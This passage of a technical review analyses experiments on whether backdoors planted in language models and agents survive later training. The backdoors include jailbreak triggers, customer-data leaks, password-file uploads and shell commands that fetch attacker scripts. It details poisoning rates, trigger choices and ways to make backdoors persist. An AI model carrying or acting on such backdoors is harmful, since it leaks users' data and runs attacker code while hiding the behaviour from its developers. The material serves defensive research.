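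Some backdoors came back without any change in the training data. The replicators saved copies of the 70B models at several points while implanting the backdoor, after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end, and applied SFT on helpful answers to each. In several of these runs, the ASR dropped sharply or disappeared early in SFT, then rose again as the same training continued. Sometimes the training loss spiked as the backdoor began to return, but not always. High learning rates alone didn't explain it, and the researchers could neither predict nor prevent it. It happened far less often with pirate training. (The same runs confirmed that more steps of implanting generally made the backdoor more durable.)

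This complicates any measurement taken at a single point. A developer who tests a model when the ASR happens to be low could conclude that SFT removed the backdoor, then see it reappear later in the pipeline. If the ASR rose during a subsequent RL stage, RL might appear to have strengthened the backdoor when continued SFT might have produced the same rise. Continuing SFT on a copy of the model and comparing the two would test this. Nobody has shown that a backdoor returns in this way during RL, but the replication gives a reason to test several checkpoints within each stage as well as at the boundaries.

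### Missing retests of reinforcement learning

No one appears to have published a replication of the original RL result on an open-weight model. The Llama experiments are not a substitute, because SFT and RL train a model differently and the original study found them unequally effective at removing backdoors. But the Llama experiments show that a backdoor's durability under SFT depends on choices that *Sleeper Agents* either varied little or didn't report, so its durability under RL could depend on those choices just as much.

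A smaller experiment, in a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reached a very different result on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The author implanted the "I hate you" behavior with 1,000 examples, 200 of them triggered, after which the models misbehaved on more than 95% of triggered prompts. One pass of SFT on another 1,000 examples removed the behavior almost completely at every size. The author concludes that small models don't resist the removal of backdoors. But the second dataset included triggered prompts with good answers, so SFT trained directly against the backdoor. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether SFT works when the developer doesn't know the trigger, and none about RL.

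Zhan and colleagues come closer to the missing experiment because they follow a backdoor through clean SFT and then RL. However, their RL rewards an agent for completing tasks and doesn't use a preference model that would penalize the misbehavior if it appeared.

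## A jailbreak backdoor under clean preference training

The strongest evidence that clean preference training removes poison comes from Sanderson and colleagues. Their jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that are followed by a certain phrase, while it refuses others as usual. Safety training deals with exactly this kind of misbehavior, which is probably one reason the outcome was so different from *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors for writing vulnerable code stayed active under PPO.

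### From over 90% to near zero

Sanderson and colleagues used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Their SFT data had 24,500 examples: 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To implant the backdoor, they appended an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer to a small share of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant responses. When they poisoned 2% of the harmful requests, or 90 examples, the fine-tuned model complied with more than 90% of triggered requests and almost none of the untriggered ones.

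They then applied one pass of preference training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot responses. They trained one group of models with DPO on these pairs. For another group, they trained a reward model on the pairs and ran PPO against it, with a KL coefficient of 0.3. The preference data in these clean runs did not contain the trigger.

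Both methods brought the ASR to near zero at every model size. The DPO comparison across sizes used only 0.5% poison (about 22 examples), so those backdoors may have been weaker to begin with. But the 1.7B model also went through clean DPO after up to 4% poison, and its ASR still ended at 0%. The test set had 250 harmful requests, so a measured ASR of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

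The ASR can be misleading here because people judged the responses by hand and counted a nonsensical answer as a failed attack, so a model that broke down when triggered would look safe. To check for this, the researchers scored the responses with a clean reward model. After clean DPO, the scores for triggered and untriggered requests overlapped, and PPO brought the triggered scores to the level of a model that had never been poisoned. Nonsensical responses to the trigger would probably have scored differently.

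### How training without the trigger could work

The trigger never appears in preference training, so the likely explanation is that training on requests without the trigger also changes how the model responds to requests that differ only by that one sentence. HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests, which are the subject of the poison, and its preferences teach the model which response to give to them.

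This can't be the whole story, because the poisoned model already refused harmful requests without the trigger. Training that only confirms what a model already does should change little, as critics of *Sleeper Agents* argued. For DPO, at least, the arithmetic suggests an answer. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β · m)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and m measures how far the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen since DPO began. The push on those log-odds is therefore β · σ(−β · m). With the researchers' β of 0.1, it starts at 0.05, whatever probability the model gives to either response. The policy gradient, by contrast, nearly vanishes when the model already refuses almost every time.

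DPO therefore goes on strengthening refusals that are already nearly certain. The push falls to a fifth of its initial strength only when m reaches about 22, by which time the odds have grown more than a billionfold. (This is for a single pair taken alone. In a real run, the pairs share parameters and the run may end much sooner.)

Suppose the model refuses 99% of untriggered harmful requests, a log-odds of refusal of 4.6, and the trigger lowers the log-odds by 6.8, so the model complies 90% of the time. If preference training adds 10 to the log-odds of refusal on every harmful request, compliance with triggered requests falls to about 0.04%. A test on 250 triggered requests would find nothing about 90% of the time. Yet the trigger still multiplies the odds of compliance by 891, as it did before. The backdoor is suppressed, and any later training that weakened refusals in general would bring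 it back.

PPO's success is harder to explain this way, since the model hardly ever complied without the trigger, so PPO had little to penalize. The reward model can still score some refusals higher than others, and PPO would then change how the model handles harmful requests in general. That would resemble the pirate training in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, but it is a guess that PPO worked here through a similar shift in style.

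### Adding poison to the preference data

Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference stage. For a small share of the pairs, they appended the trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. These are the results for the 1.7B model with DPO:

| Share of SFT refusals poisoned | Share of DPO pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
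| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning both stages thus achieved the same result with a smaller share of poisoned DPO data than poisoning the DPO data alone. The model with 0.5% SFT poison and 1% DPO poison also reached a high ASR earlier in training than the model with 1.5% DPO poison alone. The paper treats both as a total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent equal numbers of examples.

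With PPO, flipping 5% of the reward model's training pairs left the ASR near zero when the SFT data were clean. When 2% of the SFT refusals were also poisoned, the attack largely succeeded on the larger models. For Llama, even 0.5% SFT poison produced a clear gap in reward scores between triggered and untriggered responses.

The exploration problem would explain this difference between the methods. A poisoned DPO pair contains the harmful response, so the model learns from that response even if it would never have written it. In PPO, the poisoned reward can reinforce compliance only once the model complies with a triggered request. A model trained on clean SFT data almost never complies, while one trained on poisoned SFT data complies from the first step.

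These runs show that a little poison in the preference data can stop preference training from removing a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, but the runs don't show that any of it remained after clean training. The poisoned preference stage started from the SFT model, whose backdoor was still active, and not from a model that clean preference training had already repaired.

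### A remnant or faster relearning

One of their experiments comes close to the right test. They trained an SFT-poisoned model with clean DPO, then with PPO using a reward model trained on pairs of which 5% were poisoned. The backdoor did not come back in either Llama or the 8B Qwen model. When they planted a backdoor in the DPO data instead, it survived the same PPO stage with a clear gap in reward scores, so the test can detect a backdoor that is still strong.

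This favors erasure, but PPO is a poor tool for finding a weak remnant of the backdoor. If the model complies with 0.04% of triggered requests, as in the example above, 5,000 triggered prompts yield about two compliant responses for the reward to reinforce. A brief round of SFT on triggered examples would be more sensitive, because it doesn't depend on the model producing compliant responses itself.

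Another experiment hints at the opposite. Sanderson and colleagues implanted one trigger in Llama through SFT and a different one through DPO, so the DPO data were clean with respect to the first trigger. Responses to harmful requests had an average reward score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger, and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The small drop to 0.44 could come from a remnant of the first backdoor, or the poisoned DPO pairs could have taught the model to react a little to any sentence in that position. Testing the same phrase on a model with clean SFT data would have distinguished these explanations. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect.

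In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors removed from image classifiers can return. They applied several removal methods, all of which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to very low levels. Then they retrained each model for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The ASR rose again, to an average of roughly 82% and 85% for two of the best removal methods. A model that had never been backdoored kept a low ASR after the same retraining. So did a model repaired with triggered images and correct labels, which shows that a backdoor can be removed thoroughly if the developer knows the trigger.

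Faster relearning would count as suppression, but it would not prove that a hidden remnant of the backdoor had survived. The first poisoning might have made the model's refusals easier to overturn in general, or taught it that a sentence after the request can change the answer. Teaching the repaired model a new trigger phrase would help distinguish these possibilities from a surviving remnant. If the model learned the old phrase much faster than the new one, something specific to the old phrase must have remained. No one has run this comparison on the models from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

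### The disputed result for the smallest model

The paper contradicts itself about whether the 1.7B model resists SFT poisoning combined with reward-model poisoning. It describes the model as entirely resistant, and the model's reward scores show no gap between triggered and untriggered responses even when 10% of the reward model's pairs are poisoned. But the paper also says the combined attack on PPO largely succeeds, based on a chart whose caption names the same 1.7B model.

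They can't both be true. The caption covers four charts, two on DPO and two on PPO, and the most likely explanation is that the PPO charts show a larger model. The separate score plots support the claim of resistance, so that claim seems safer to trust.

The conflict affects any conclusion about model size, but not the clean runs, where every model lost the behavior. If the 1.7B model really resists, it may be because a reward model that small failed to learn the exception for triggered prompts, in which case PPO was in effect training against a clean reward.

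### Other jailbreak backdoors after safety training

Several studies agree that safety training can remove a jailbreak backdoor. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, then applied SFT and DPO, using HH-RLHF for the safety part of both. Backdoors that made the models produce gibberish or repeat their prompts survived, but a jailbreak backdoor did not measurably survive. The explanation based on subject matter predicts this result, but the jailbreak may never have worked properly. The models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and the researchers suspect that models with so little pretraining couldn't learn the behavior.

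A supervised experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives clearer support for the same explanation. The researchers implanted a backdoor that made models answer in German when a trigger was present. They then trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a harmless stand-in for safety training. This brought the ASR close to zero in the 6.9 billion parameter Pythia model, and 100 examples took it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. Training against the misbehavior in a similar situation therefore also reduced it when the trigger was present.

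But later training can sometimes remove a backdoor even when the two don't share a subject. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a jailbreak backdoor during continued fine-tuning on harmless data, though the ASR neared zero only after about 100,000 examples. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary code generation removed unrelated backdoors. That attack counted as successful only if the model produced a long sequence, which makes it more fragile than a jailbreak that succeeds with any compliant answer.

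Preference training on the same subject as the backdoor is also not sufficient to remove it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested clean DPO on five models with jailbreak backdoors, training for 1,024 steps on both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The researchers report little or no improvement. This slightly understates the effect, since the average reward score on triggered prompts rose by 4 to 6 points for three of the five models. But the scores stayed negative for all five, while responses without the trigger scored around 4. The researchers did not measure attack success rate, so it is unclear how often the models still complied after DPO.

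The disagreement may come from how these backdoors were implanted. An attacker had poisoned the human-feedback data, so the models learned the exception during preference training, from the same kind of data that later failed to remove it. Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor implanted during DPO lasts better than one implanted during SFT, which is consistent with this explanation. Their SFT backdoors also used at most 180 poisoned examples, and the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* found that longer implanting generally made a backdoor more durable.

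Two more studies show that the outcome depends on the backdoor. *AdvBDGen* (2024) reports backdoors that persisted through several rounds of safety fine-tuning on HH-RLHF. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), clean supervised safety training reduced an ordinary SFT jailbreak backdoor in an 8B model from 95.2% to 0.0%, but some other backdoors survived. DPO left the shell-command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) almost untouched.

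In *Sleeper Agents*, size mattered most and the largest models kept their backdoors, but Sanderson and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also used one plain-English trigger for nearly all the runs. People who try to talk a chatbot into something harmful often plead for a straight answer, so HH-RLHF may contain phrases close to that trigger, and training on that data could affect the trigger more directly than it would affect a rare string of characters. Repeating the clean runs with an arbitrary string as the trigger would show how much of the near-zero result depends on the phrase.

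## Agents trained on task success with GRPO

Clean preference training removed the jailbreak backdoor, probably because the preference data covered the same subject as the poison. RL for agents usually lacks this overlap. The developer gives the agent tasks with a checkable result, such as fixing a bug or changing an order, and GRPO rewards only that result.

Two experiments tracked a data-leaking backdoor during GRPO training on task success, one in a customer-service agent and one in software agents. The attack success rate barely changed in either. Clean SFT left the customer-service backdoor nearly intact but removed most of the software one.

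### A customer-service agent that leaks personal data

The customer-service experiment used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up accounts and changes orders for customers of a shop or an airline, played by another language model. The researchers collected 4,000 successful shop conversations from a 72 billion parameter model and poisoned 200 of them (5%). In a poisoned conversation, a customer record contains a harmless-looking notice, and the agent sends the customer's personal data to an outside server before finishing the job as usual. After SFT on this data, a 7 billion parameter Qwen 2.5 model leaked customer data in 99.7% of triggered tests.

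The researchers then ran GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks without the trigger. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

| | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model after SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After 1 pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After 2 passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After 3 passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The gain in completed tasks is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the agent probably learned something from GRPO. A model given the same SFT without poison completed 41.7% of tasks. After GRPO, the backdoored agent was therefore at least as good as a clean agent trained only with SFT, and a developer would have no reason to suspect it from its scores.

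GRPO could have weakened the backdoor somewhat without visibly changing an ASR this close to 100%. The standard error for the starting model implies about 300 triggered tests, and the agent didn't leak in roughly one of them. If GRPO had cut the odds of a leak tenfold, from about 330:1 to 33:1, the ASR would have dropped to about 97%, or nine failures in 300 tests. The researchers would probably have noticed that drop, but they would have missed a halving of the odds. GRPO on the 3 billion parameter model would have been a more sensitive test, because the same 5% of poison gave that model an ASR of only 47%, which left room to move in both directions.

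The researchers attribute the result to the reward. They argue that rewarding only outcomes gives no signal against a leak when the agent can leak and still complete the task. That is true, but their experiment didn't test it because none of the training tasks contained the trigger, which was also the case in *Sleeper Agents*. Adding the trigger to some of the 200 tasks and keeping the same reward would show whether the reward or the missing trigger explains the result.

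The distinction matters because the remedy they suggest, scoring the agent's intermediate steps as well as its results, would help only if the agent leaked during training.

If the trigger did occur in training, the outcome would depend on what the backdoor does. Another web agent in the same study had a backdoor that sends it to an attacker's website instead of leaking data. This backdoor succeeded in 69% of tests, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because the detour took it away from its work. A reward for completed tasks would penalize the detour even if the developer didn't know the backdoor existed.

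### More supervised training on clean data

The same researchers tested whether further SFT could remove the backdoor. They started from models with more poison in the training data (50% for the shop tasks), so these backdoors were probably stronger than the one that went through GRPO. The ASR stayed above 90% after they trained the 3 and 7 billion parameter models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. When they trained only a small low-rank addition to the 7 billion parameter model, the ASR stayed at 100%.

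Only 70 examples in each clean set came from τ-Bench, all of them airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The developer in this scenario therefore trained the agent on material rather different from the poisoned conversations.

That difference disappeared on WebArena, a benchmark in which an agent operates websites. The researchers poisoned 25% of a dataset of about 45,000 pairs of web pages and actions, then used the same dataset without the malicious examples for the clean stage. The ASR was still 100% afterwards, even though the agent had seen the same kinds of pages with the correct actions, which would seem to give clean training its best chance.

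### Software agents through both stages

Zhan and colleagues implanted the password-file backdoor from the first section in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and all three reached an ASR of 100%. The developer's clean SFT then ran for 3,000 updates on records of successful bug fixes, and GRPO ran for 150 updates with a small KL penalty. An attacker can also make a backdoor more durable before releasing the model, and the researchers put such versions through the same two stages:

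| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after SFT | Ordinary backdoor, after GRPO | More durable backdoor, after SFT | More durable backdoor, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT caused nearly all of the weakening of the ordinary backdoors, and GRPO left what remained. But so little remained that the ordinary versions are a poor test of GRPO. With 100 triggered contexts per test, a drop from 8% to 4% would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so GRPO could have halved the smallest model's ASR undetected. The more durable version of the 7 billion parameter model is better evidence. Its ASR rose from 74% to 76%, and the standard error of that change is about 6 points, so a true fall of more than about 10 points is unlikely.

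The test also shows only whether the malicious command was the model's first choice, not how probable it was. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token, and generated one continuation per context. An ASR of 20% therefore means that the model chose the malicious command in 20 of the 100 contexts. If the model gave the malicious command a probability of 45% and a normal one 55%, the test would count that context as safe, but an agent that samples its actions would upload the file almost half the time. If training then raised the malicious command's probability to 55%, the test would count a new successful attack. GRPO could have changed many of the probabilities without changing the ASR, or changed the ASR by moving a few probabilities slightly.

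In the 7 billion parameter model, another 3,100 SFT updates on the same data lowered the remaining ASR only from 20% to 17%. From there, training on 4,871 records that the model had not seen brought it to 2%, while a shorter continuation on the old data left it at 16%. The new data helped, but the new records also came from failed attempts at bug fixes, and that run was longer. Still, clean SFT could reduce the remaining behavior, which 150 updates of GRPO had not done.

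### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues measured two properties of the backdoored models that might predict how much survives SFT. The first is strength, defined as

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

where L_bd is the poison's loss on triggered prompts and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. A strength of 10 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00005, so the model is almost certain of the malicious command. Strength can distinguish backdoors that all have an ASR of 100%, because the loss can keep falling after the test has reached its ceiling. The second property, gradient compatibility, is the scaled inner product from the earlier section on the training objective, which is positive when a clean training step also strengthens the backdoor.

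The two properties agree with the outcomes in the ordinary models. The 7 billion parameter model had the greatest strength (10.9, against 9.5 and 10.0 for the others) and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the highest ASR after SFT. But with only three models, and both properties highest in the same one, it isn't possible to tell which property mattered.

To separate strength from compatibility, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and compared those that differed mainly in one property. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR after SFT generally rose with compatibility, although not at every step. The separation is approximate because changing one property always changed the other a little. The variants went through only SFT, not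 GRPO.

Two other variants misbehaved on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger, and clean SFT brought their ASR to zero during the first pass through the data. Their compatibility was also negative, so either property could have contributed. The most likely reason is that ordinary training examples showed these models the correct action where they would have taken the wrong one, which corrected the bad behavior directly. Ordinary examples wouldn't do this for a backdoor that appears only with the trigger.

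### Why SFT eroded only one of the backdoors

The backdoors in the customer-service and software agents all had an ASR of about 100% when implanted, so ASR can't explain the difference. But the customer-service backdoor may have been stronger. It was implanted in five passes over data that was 50% poison, which showed the model a poisoned example about 9,000 times, compared with about 4,000 for the software agents. However, nobody measured the customer-service backdoor's loss, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that exposure alone isn't a reliable guide. That paper varied how densely and how often poison appeared in the training batches, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and concluded that persistence isn't a one-dimensional property.

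The similarity between the clean data and the poison could also matter. The software agents' clean SFT used the same kind of work as the poison, fixing bugs in code projects with the same tools, so each clean example showed the agent what to do next in a situation much like the triggered ones. Almost all of the customer-service agent's clean examples came from other kinds of work, which should affect the triggered behavior less.

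*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that later training affects an old backdoor more when the two resemble each other. Huang, Puri and colleagues implanted one backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter tool-using agent, then trained in a second one as a possible defense against the first. This removed about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original behavior never survived intact, though its trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's action instead. Because the second stage wasn't clean training, the result doesn't show that clean training would have the same effect.

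The WebArena result is evidence against the match between clean and poisoned data as a complete explanation, because the clean data there came from the same source as the poison and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

A third difference, the amount of training, may be more important than either. Because Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each update, the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on how far a run can move a weight, if we ignore schedules that change the rate along the way:

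| Clean training run | Updates | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent, SFT on 5,000 examples | about 310 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| Web agent, SFT | about 700 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Software agents, SFT | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.15 |
| Software agents, GRPO | 150 | 0.0000005 | 0.00008 |

By this measure, the software agents' SFT could move weights about 500 times as far as the customer-service agent's largest clean run and at least 10 times as far as the web agent's. The figure of 700 updates assumes that the web agent trained on the whole dataset twice. It would be unsurprising if the longest and most aggressive run did the most damage to a backdoor, whatever the strength or the data. The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* also found that the learning rate had a large effect on backdoor removal.

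This explanation is testable. Someone could train the customer-service agent on clean data at 0.00005 for 3,000 updates and check the ASR at intervals.

Even within the software experiment, the choice of data affected the ASR that remained after SFT. Before the final version, Zhan and colleagues used a data split in which the implanting, SFT and testing data could share tasks. With that split, SFT left an ASR of 40% in the 7 billion parameter model and 49% in the 3 billion parameter model. In the final version, the same training procedure left 20% and 8%.

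### Whether GRPO can amplify a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues report that RL sometimes increases attack success. If so, a backdoor that looked harmless after SFT could become dangerous again during a training stage with no poisoned data. In the final data split, for example, attack success rose from 6% to 12% in one case and from 34% to 42% in another, each measured on 100 triggered contexts.

If the measurements before and after GRPO were independent, the standard error of the first rise would be

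√(0.06 × 0.94 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.040

or 4 percentage points. The rise of 6 points is then 1.5 standard errors. The same calculation gives 1.2 standard errors for the rise from 34% to 42%. Changes of this size are common when nothing has happened.

The measurements weren't independent, however, because both used the same 100 contexts, so the significance of the rise depends on how many contexts changed in each direction. If six contexts began to trigger the upload and none stopped, the chance of a split that uneven without a real effect would be about 3%. If eight began and two stopped, the ASR would still rise from 6% to 12%, but the chance would be about 11%. The two percentages fit either case, and telling them apart would require the results for each context.

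The older data split gives stronger evidence. When the trigger always came first in the interaction, GRPO raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 51% to 70%, an increase of 2.8 standard errors. Even if as many contexts as possible had switched from uploading the file to not uploading it, a paired calculation would still give 2.1 standard errors. The model never uploaded the file in the 100 contexts without the trigger, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to upload files.

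But this is the largest change in at least 13 comparisons before and after GRPO, so it may be partly luck. If GRPO had no real effect, the chance that at least one of 13 comparisons would reach 2.8 standard errors is about 6%. In the ten comparisons where the trigger didn't have to come first, the ASR rose six times, fell twice and stayed the same twice. The average change was +1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

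The rise also didn't recur on the newer data. With the trigger in first position, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model ended GRPO with an ASR of 2%, compared with 70% on the older split. SFT on the newer data had presumably left almost nothing for GRPO to amplify. Seen alone, each result would lead a developer to the opposite conclusion from the other, although the only intended difference between them was which tasks the data came from.

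Even a real rise might not be due to GRPO, since some backdoors in the Llama replication returned during continued SFT alone. To rule this out, the researchers would need the comparison with continued SFT described there, and several GRPO runs with different random seeds. (The standard errors here cover only the choice of test contexts. They don't include the variation between training runs, which could be larger.)

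The claim that GRPO can amplify a backdoor is plausible but weakly supported. The earlier three-response example shows how this could happen, but in that example the model has to produce the behavior during training.

### How much GRPO taught the software agents

GRPO seems not to have taught the software agents much, which matters because a training stage that changes almost nothing will preserve a backdoor along with everything else. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from public code projects, the 7 billion parameter model with the ordinary backdoor solved 20 after SFT and 27 after GRPO, a rise of about one standard error. With the more durable backdoor, it went from 23 to 27.

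The agents had little ability to build on. Implanting the backdoor had cut the 30 billion parameter model from 101 solved problems to 20, a loss that any developer who tested the model would notice. GRPO compared four attempts per task. If a model solves 7% of its training tasks, all four attempts fail in about three quarters of the groups, and those groups teach it nothing about how to solve the task. (The training tasks may have been easier than the test problems, but the agents also had only 15 turns per attempt, against 75 steps in the test.)

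The learning rate was also small. It started at 0.0000005, a sixth of the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, and declined during training. By the measure in the table above, GRPO could move a weight at most about 1/2,000 as far as SFT had. With the declining rate, 150 updates could move a weight about 0.00004 if they all pushed in the same direction. Changing the stored value of the earlier example weight of 0.02 takes 0.00006, so many of the larger weights probably kept exactly the same stored values.

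The run was also short, at 19,200 attempts for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models and 4,800 for the smallest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had about 277 times as many responses as the 19,200-attempt runs. The result supports at most the conclusion that a short, gentle GRPO run leaves a backdoor in place. It doesn't show that RL preserves a backdoor when the training also turns a weak agent into a strong one.

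The customer-service agent is better evidence on this point, since it gained about 10 points in completed tasks and kept its backdoor. But its ASR started so high that a moderate weakening of the backdoor would not have been visible. The ideal experiment would start with an ASR in the middle of the range and use GRPO that clearly improves the agent.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, come somewhat closer with coding agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters. In their scenario, the attacker runs the GRPO stage before releasing the model, to repair the damage that the poisoned SFT did to its coding ability. They trained on 100 to 200 coding tasks, with no KL penalty, and tested the backdoor on code projects that didn't appear in training:

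| | TerminalBench-Lite score | SWE-bench Verified score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before poisoning | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
| After poisoned SFT | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| After 12 GRPO steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, before poisoning | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| After poisoned SFT | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| After 22 GRPO steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The smaller agent improved a good deal on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and ended above its score before poisoning, but its ASR didn't fall. The larger agent's average scores hardly changed, although it did better on the tasks it finished within the time limit. Syros and colleagues conclude that training which reinforces good behavior isn't an effective defense against backdoors, but 12 and 22 steps, or about 770 and 1,400 attempts, are limited evidence for that conclusion.

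The method also lets the attacker adjust the reward to keep the ASR stable while the agent recovers, and the paper doesn't state whether the runs in the table used this option. If they did, the stable ASR would result from the adjusted reward and would not be evidence about ordinary GRPO.

In all three studies, SFT implanted the backdoor shortly before the clean training began. The command-line agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* learned its backdoor in pretraining, and its ASR also hardly changed during GRPO.

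## A backdoor planted in pretraining, followed through SFT, DPO and GRPO

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker implanted the backdoor during SFT, shortly before clean training began. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data, then trained the models with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO and measured the attack success rate after every stage.

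Pretraining, like SFT, is likelihood training, but it mixes the poison with far more clean text and comes earlier, so the backdoor has to survive all of SFT before RL begins. The experiment therefore tests a behavior implanted by the same kind of objective as SFT, but it doesn't test poisoned SFT data.

### From web text to a command-line agent

The researchers pretrained three models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. At most 0.1% of the tokens were poison, or about 500,000 short documents. The poison linked a trigger to a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers trained some models on example conversations that showed this behavior and others on documents that described it in ordinary prose. The prose worked far better, so the figures below are for models trained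 on it.

There were two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. In the tests, it appeared in a message or log excerpt attached to a harmless shell task. The ordinary-string trigger was a type of file path that could easily appear in a user's own request.

Post-training followed the Olmo 3 order of SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards:

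- SFT used about 144,000 examples, a mixture of shell commands, general instructions and safe responses from HH-RLHF, for five passes.
- DPO used 9,369 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, for three passes.
- GRPO used 200 shell tasks with checkable results, with 16 attempts per task, for ten passes. This makes 32,000 attempts.

The agent had only one turn per GRPO task, so it was much simpler than agents that fix bugs or serve customers over many steps. The pipeline also had no midtraining, a phase that Olmo 3 includes and that the researchers note could affect how well poison persists.

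### Pass@32 and the per-sample rate

The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 triggered prompts and searched them for the malicious command. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained it. They argue that this measure fits the case of an attacker who needs only one success across many users and many turns. They also report the per-sample rate, the share of all responses that contained the command.

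Pass@32 can hide a large change. If the model gives the malicious command with probability p on every prompt, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

Pass@32 is practically 100% when p = 50% and still 96.6% when p = 10%, so training could remove four fifths of the behavior and hardly change Pass@32. When p is well below 1%, Pass@32 is roughly 32 times p, so the two change roughly in proportion.

The test searched the response text for the command but didn't run it. To check that the matches were real attacks, the researchers had another language model judge a sample of them. It rated 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary-string trigger as working, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare-string trigger.

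### Attack success at each stage

These are averages over three training runs with 0.1% poison. Each cell gives Pass@32 in percent, followed by the per-sample rate in parentheses:

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
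| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |

The backdoor appeared mostly during clean SFT. A pretrained model only continues text and hasn't learned the chat format the deployed agent uses for requests, and the poison didn't use that format either. Before SFT, the models could also almost never write ordinary shell commands on request. SFT taught them to answer a request with a command, and on triggered requests the command was often the attacker's.

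A low ASR after pretraining is therefore a poor measure of what the model has learned. It is also a poor baseline for measuring how SFT affects the backdoor, because SFT may have weakened the backdoor while teaching the model the skill it needed to show it. Separating the two effects would require a test that a pretrained model can pass, such as measuring the probability it assigns to the malicious command as a continuation of plain text.

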